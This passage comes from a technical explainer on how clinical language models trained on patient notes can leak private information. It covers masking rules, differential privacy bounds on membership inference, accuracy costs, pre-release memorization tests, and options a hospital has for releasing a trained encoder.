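Clinicians often copy text from one note into the next, so a model can train on the same sentence about a patient many times. In the June 2026 evaluation, 37.5% of the memorized passages that were clinically revealing and unique to one patient appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. Removing the copies should reduce memorization, but deduplication gives no formal guarantee (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026, *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*). It also misses a diagnosis that doctors restate in different words.

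The masking rule in *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* protects patients by never hiding identifying words during training, including direct identifiers, such as names, and any word that occurs in only one patient's records. The rule also usually covers misspelled names that de-identification software overlooks, because a misspelling will usually occur in only one patient's records.

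The rule reduced accuracy only slightly. About 60% of the distinct words in the test records each appeared in only one patient's records, but these words made up less than 3% of the text. Models trained under the rule were as good as ordinary ones at identifying smokers and conditions linked to obesity. The table shows the share of training patients that a membership attack identified at a 1% false positive rate.

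| Training method | BERT | RoBERTa Large |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masking | 10.9% | 31.1% |
| Identifiers replaced with "X", then ordinary masking | 15.3% | 26.6% |
| Identifiers and one-patient words never hidden | 1.7% | 2.3% |

The last row is limited evidence that the rule protects patients' privacy. The attack counted how many of the words unique to a patient's notes the model predicted, and the rule stops the model from learning to predict those words. An attack that compares whole notes with a reference model might still succeed.

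The rule also leaves names visible as context. Many patients have HIV, so training can hide "HIV" in "Maria Peeters has HIV" and adjust the model to predict it from her name, which is the link an attacker wants. Replacing names before training would close this gap, though in the same experiments RoBERTa Large then restored 79% of hidden words instead of 83%. The researchers acknowledge that their dataset was small and that the method has no formal guarantee.

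### Differential privacy and its limit on attacks

Differential privacy does come with a guarantee. In the usual method, the developer caps how far any one record can move the weights in each training step and adds random noise to every update. Jagannatha and colleagues give the standard definition. Take a dataset D and a second dataset D′ that differs from it in one record. For every set S of possible trained models,

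P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can affect the result, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for that limit to fail, usually below one divided by the number of records.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let D include Maria's record and D′ leave it out. An attacker examines the trained model and decides whether to accuse her of being in the data. Let S be all the models that would lead to an accusation. If her record was in the data, the chance of getting a model in S is the attack's true positive rate (TPR). If it wasn't, the chance is the false positive rate (FPR). Substituting gives

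TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Since S can be any set, the limit holds for every attack, including attacks that use the weights, unlimited computing power or methods nobody has invented yet. Testing cannot establish a limit that covers every attack. The table gives the limit at a 1% false positive rate, ignoring δ.

| Epsilon | Most members that any attack can flag |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
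| 3 | 20.1% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 8 | No useful limit |

At an epsilon of 8 the formula gives a limit of 2,981%, which rules out nothing. The limit passes 100% once epsilon exceeds about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. Training with a larger epsilon may still reduce leakage in practice. Jagannatha and colleagues measured negligible leakage from clinical models with epsilons in the hundreds. But a hospital using such a model has only test results to rely on, because the proof sets no meaningful limit at those epsilons.

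The formula can also be turned around. If an attack succeeds, then

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

The reference-model attack flagged 60.4% of clinical BERT's training sequences at a 1% false positive rate. If the non-members used in the attack were a fair comparison, the model could not have satisfied a differential privacy guarantee with an epsilon below 4.1. A failed attack wouldn't show that a model satisfies such a guarantee, because a better attack might flag more of its training sequences.

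### When one patient has many notes

Developers usually count one piece of text as one record, but a patient may have dozens. For k records from the same person, epsilon grows to kε and delta to k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ. If epsilon is 1 per note, the limit on the chance of flagging Maria rises from 2.7% with one note to 7.4% with two and 54.6% with four. With five notes, the guarantee no longer sets a limit.

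A differential privacy guarantee may cover a unit smaller than a note. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a decoder with open weights, has an epsilon of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Repeated sequences count as separate records, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. Jagannatha and colleagues capped each patient at 50 text samples. One of their BERT models had an epsilon of 0.63 per sample, or 31 for a patient with 50 samples.

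This is a worst case, and the attacks on whole patients fell far short of it. Still, a hospital that wants to give patients a privacy guarantee should define the record as everything one patient contributed, which means training with enough noise to hide a patient's whole file.

### What the guarantee costs

Jagannatha and colleagues found that training BERT with a small epsilon degraded it too much to be practical. They measured each model's error at restoring hidden words in unseen hospital notes. Public BERT scored 3.49, and one pass of ordinary training on hospital notes reduced that to 0.59. Training with an epsilon of 0.63 raised the error to 5.65, and even an epsilon of about 400 gave 3.82, so both models did worse than public BERT.

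Later methods do better but still lose a lot of performance. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models to assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes to discharge summaries. They scored the models with micro-F1, which combines the share of true codes found with the share of assigned codes that were right and has a maximum of 1.

| Training | Best micro-F1 | Membership attack AUC |
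|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Epsilon of 6 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Epsilon of 4 | 0.29 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Epsilon of 2 | 0.26 | 0.49–0.51 |

The unprotected model was already hard to attack, perhaps because training adjusted only about half a million of its parameters. The hospital would give up a third to a half of the score to close a leak that this attack barely detected. But the attack was simple, and an average AUC can hide a few exposed patients. The training method also matters. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) found the best balance of privacy and accuracy when training adjusted all the weights.

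More data can reduce the loss in performance, because the noise averages out over larger batches. *VaultGemma* processed about 518,000 sequences per step, and its developers detected no memorization in roughly a million training samples. It still scored about as well as an ordinary model from five years earlier. Hospitals have far less text to train on.

The loss is greatest for uncommon facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained a decoder on new Wikipedia articles and checked the claims it wrote about their topics. For articles about AI, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary training and 31.6% after differentially private training with an epsilon of 8. The original model, which had never trained on the articles, got 32.9%. Models trained with differential privacy learned a fact only if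 it recurred several times. That is the intended effect for Maria's diagnosis, but a hospital may want its model to learn about a disease that only three of its patients have.

### Tests to run before release

Before training, the hospital should set aside a few thousand patients at random and never train on their notes, because some tests are impossible without this step. Comparing these patients with the training patients avoids the doubts about non-members that weaken most published attacks.

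The first test should be membership inference with a reference model, where the attacker gets only a short extract from a note. The hospital should combine the scores for each patient and report how many patients the attack flags at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%. With 5,000 held-out patients, 1% means 50 false alarms, but 0.1% means only five, too few for a precise figure. The hospital should count patients with rare diseases separately because Jagannatha and colleagues found that their data tends to leak more.

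Vakili and Dalianis (2023) show why this test isn't enough. In *Using Membership Inference Attacks to Evaluate Privacy-Preserving Language Modeling Fails*, they ran the attack by Mireshghallah and colleagues on training sentences that contained patients' names, then changed all the names and ran it again. The second run represents a hospital that replaced every real name before training, so that the model had none to leak. If the test measured the benefit of replacing names, the AUC should have been much lower in the second run, but it fell only from 0.882 to 0.865.

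The attack was detecting the rest of the sentence, which is valid evidence that the model trained on the note even when the names have been replaced. But a hospital that ran only this test would conclude that replacing the names had achieved almost nothing. The test in the masking experiments counts identifying words, so it could miss a model that had memorized everything else in the note.

The second test is to hide names and diagnoses in full notes and have the model fill them in, as attackers did with redacted emails. If the model restores more for training patients than for held-out patients, the difference comes from having trained on their records. The hospital should repeat the test with less context, down to what an appointment reminder would contain. For a model that generates text, *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* also recommends separating copied templates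 from copied text that reveals patient information. In its experiment, templates made up 36% of the copied tokens.

Planted secrets, such as the random labels in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, give a cleaner measurement. Each patient's record ended with an A or a B, and the trained model had to guess which from the rest of the record. The AUC was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for held-out patients. To check that the method could detect strong memorization, the paper also tested a model trained on only 1,000 patients until it overfitted badly, and the AUC for those patients was 1.000. Without such a check, a low score may only mean that the test doesn't work. However, the hospital must train a second model with the secrets in it, and the result applies to the released model only by analogy.

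Finally, the hospital should test attribute inference against both held-out patients and ordinary imputation, because an accurate guess may come from general medical knowledge. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases that show how hard individual results are to interpret. Given a laboratory result common in HIV patients, a model predicted HIV in over 30% of its continuations, which is sound medical reasoning. Given a 48-year-old with a history of falls, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31%, which the researchers flagged as suspicious. But heavy drinkers often fall, so this prediction could also come from medical knowledge, and only a comparison with similar patients outside the training data would show whether it did.

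### A million notes from 50,000 patients

Suppose a general hospital has trained an encoder on a million notes from 50,000 patients and wants other hospitals to adapt it for tasks such as assigning diagnosis codes. It used the best available software to replace names, removed copied text, and trained for three passes over the data. It kept notes from another 5,000 patients out of training.

Suppose the membership attack flags 6% of the training patients at a 1% false positive rate. If 5% of the people an attacker might test are in the training data, only about 24% of the flags are correct, and learning that someone was a patient at a general hospital reveals little. In the infilling test, the encoder restores hidden diagnoses for 31% of training patients and 30% of held-out patients, a gap that chance alone could produce. These results are fairly good for patient privacy.

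Open weights would still be hard to justify. The hospital could never withdraw them, so they would have to withstand future attacks, and about 2 million identifiers might remain in the notes. A differential privacy guarantee would remove the dependence on testing, but it seems out of reach. With 20 notes per patient, an epsilon of 1 for each patient means 0.05 for each note, and private training made BERT worse than its public version even at epsilons more than ten times larger.

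Offering the encoder only through an interface would keep its weights private. The hospital could return vectors without word probabilities, limit queries and add protections that work only while it controls the outputs. Segal and colleagues developed such a protection for text generators. It pulls most of a trained model's word preferences back towards those of the original model. But other hospitals would have to send their own patients' notes to the operator, and *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* notes that data agreements and hospital policies often forbid that. Those hospitals also couldn't train the encoder further, which was the reason for sharing it.

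Access under a data agreement is the best choice here. The hospital would give the weights to approved users who sign a contract not to attack the model or pass it on. If the same users could also get permission to read the de-identified notes, the encoder would add little risk. Someone could still break the contract, as happened with UK Biobank's data, but far fewer people would have the weights than after a public release. If a new attack appeared, the hospital would know whom to contact.

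Refusing all release would protect the 50,000 patients slightly better but leave patients elsewhere worse off. Refusal makes sense if the results are bad or if the hospital can offer a substitute, such as a model trained on synthetic notes.

Several facts would change the choice.

| If this were true | The better choice would be |
|---|---|
| All the patients attended an HIV clinic | No release, since membership reveals the diagnosis |
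| The notes still contained real names | No release beyond people allowed to read the original notes |
| The encoder restored diagnoses much better for training patients | Access only for people allowed to read the same notes |
| Other hospitals needed only a label and could send data that identifies nobody | An interface |
| The model stayed useful with an epsilon of about 1 for each patient's whole file | Open weights |
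| The hospital had already published the notes lawfully | Open weights |

The epsilon is the most likely of these to change with research. It would be easier to achieve if the million notes came from 500,000 patients with two notes each, because the hospital could then allow an epsilon of 0.5 per note.
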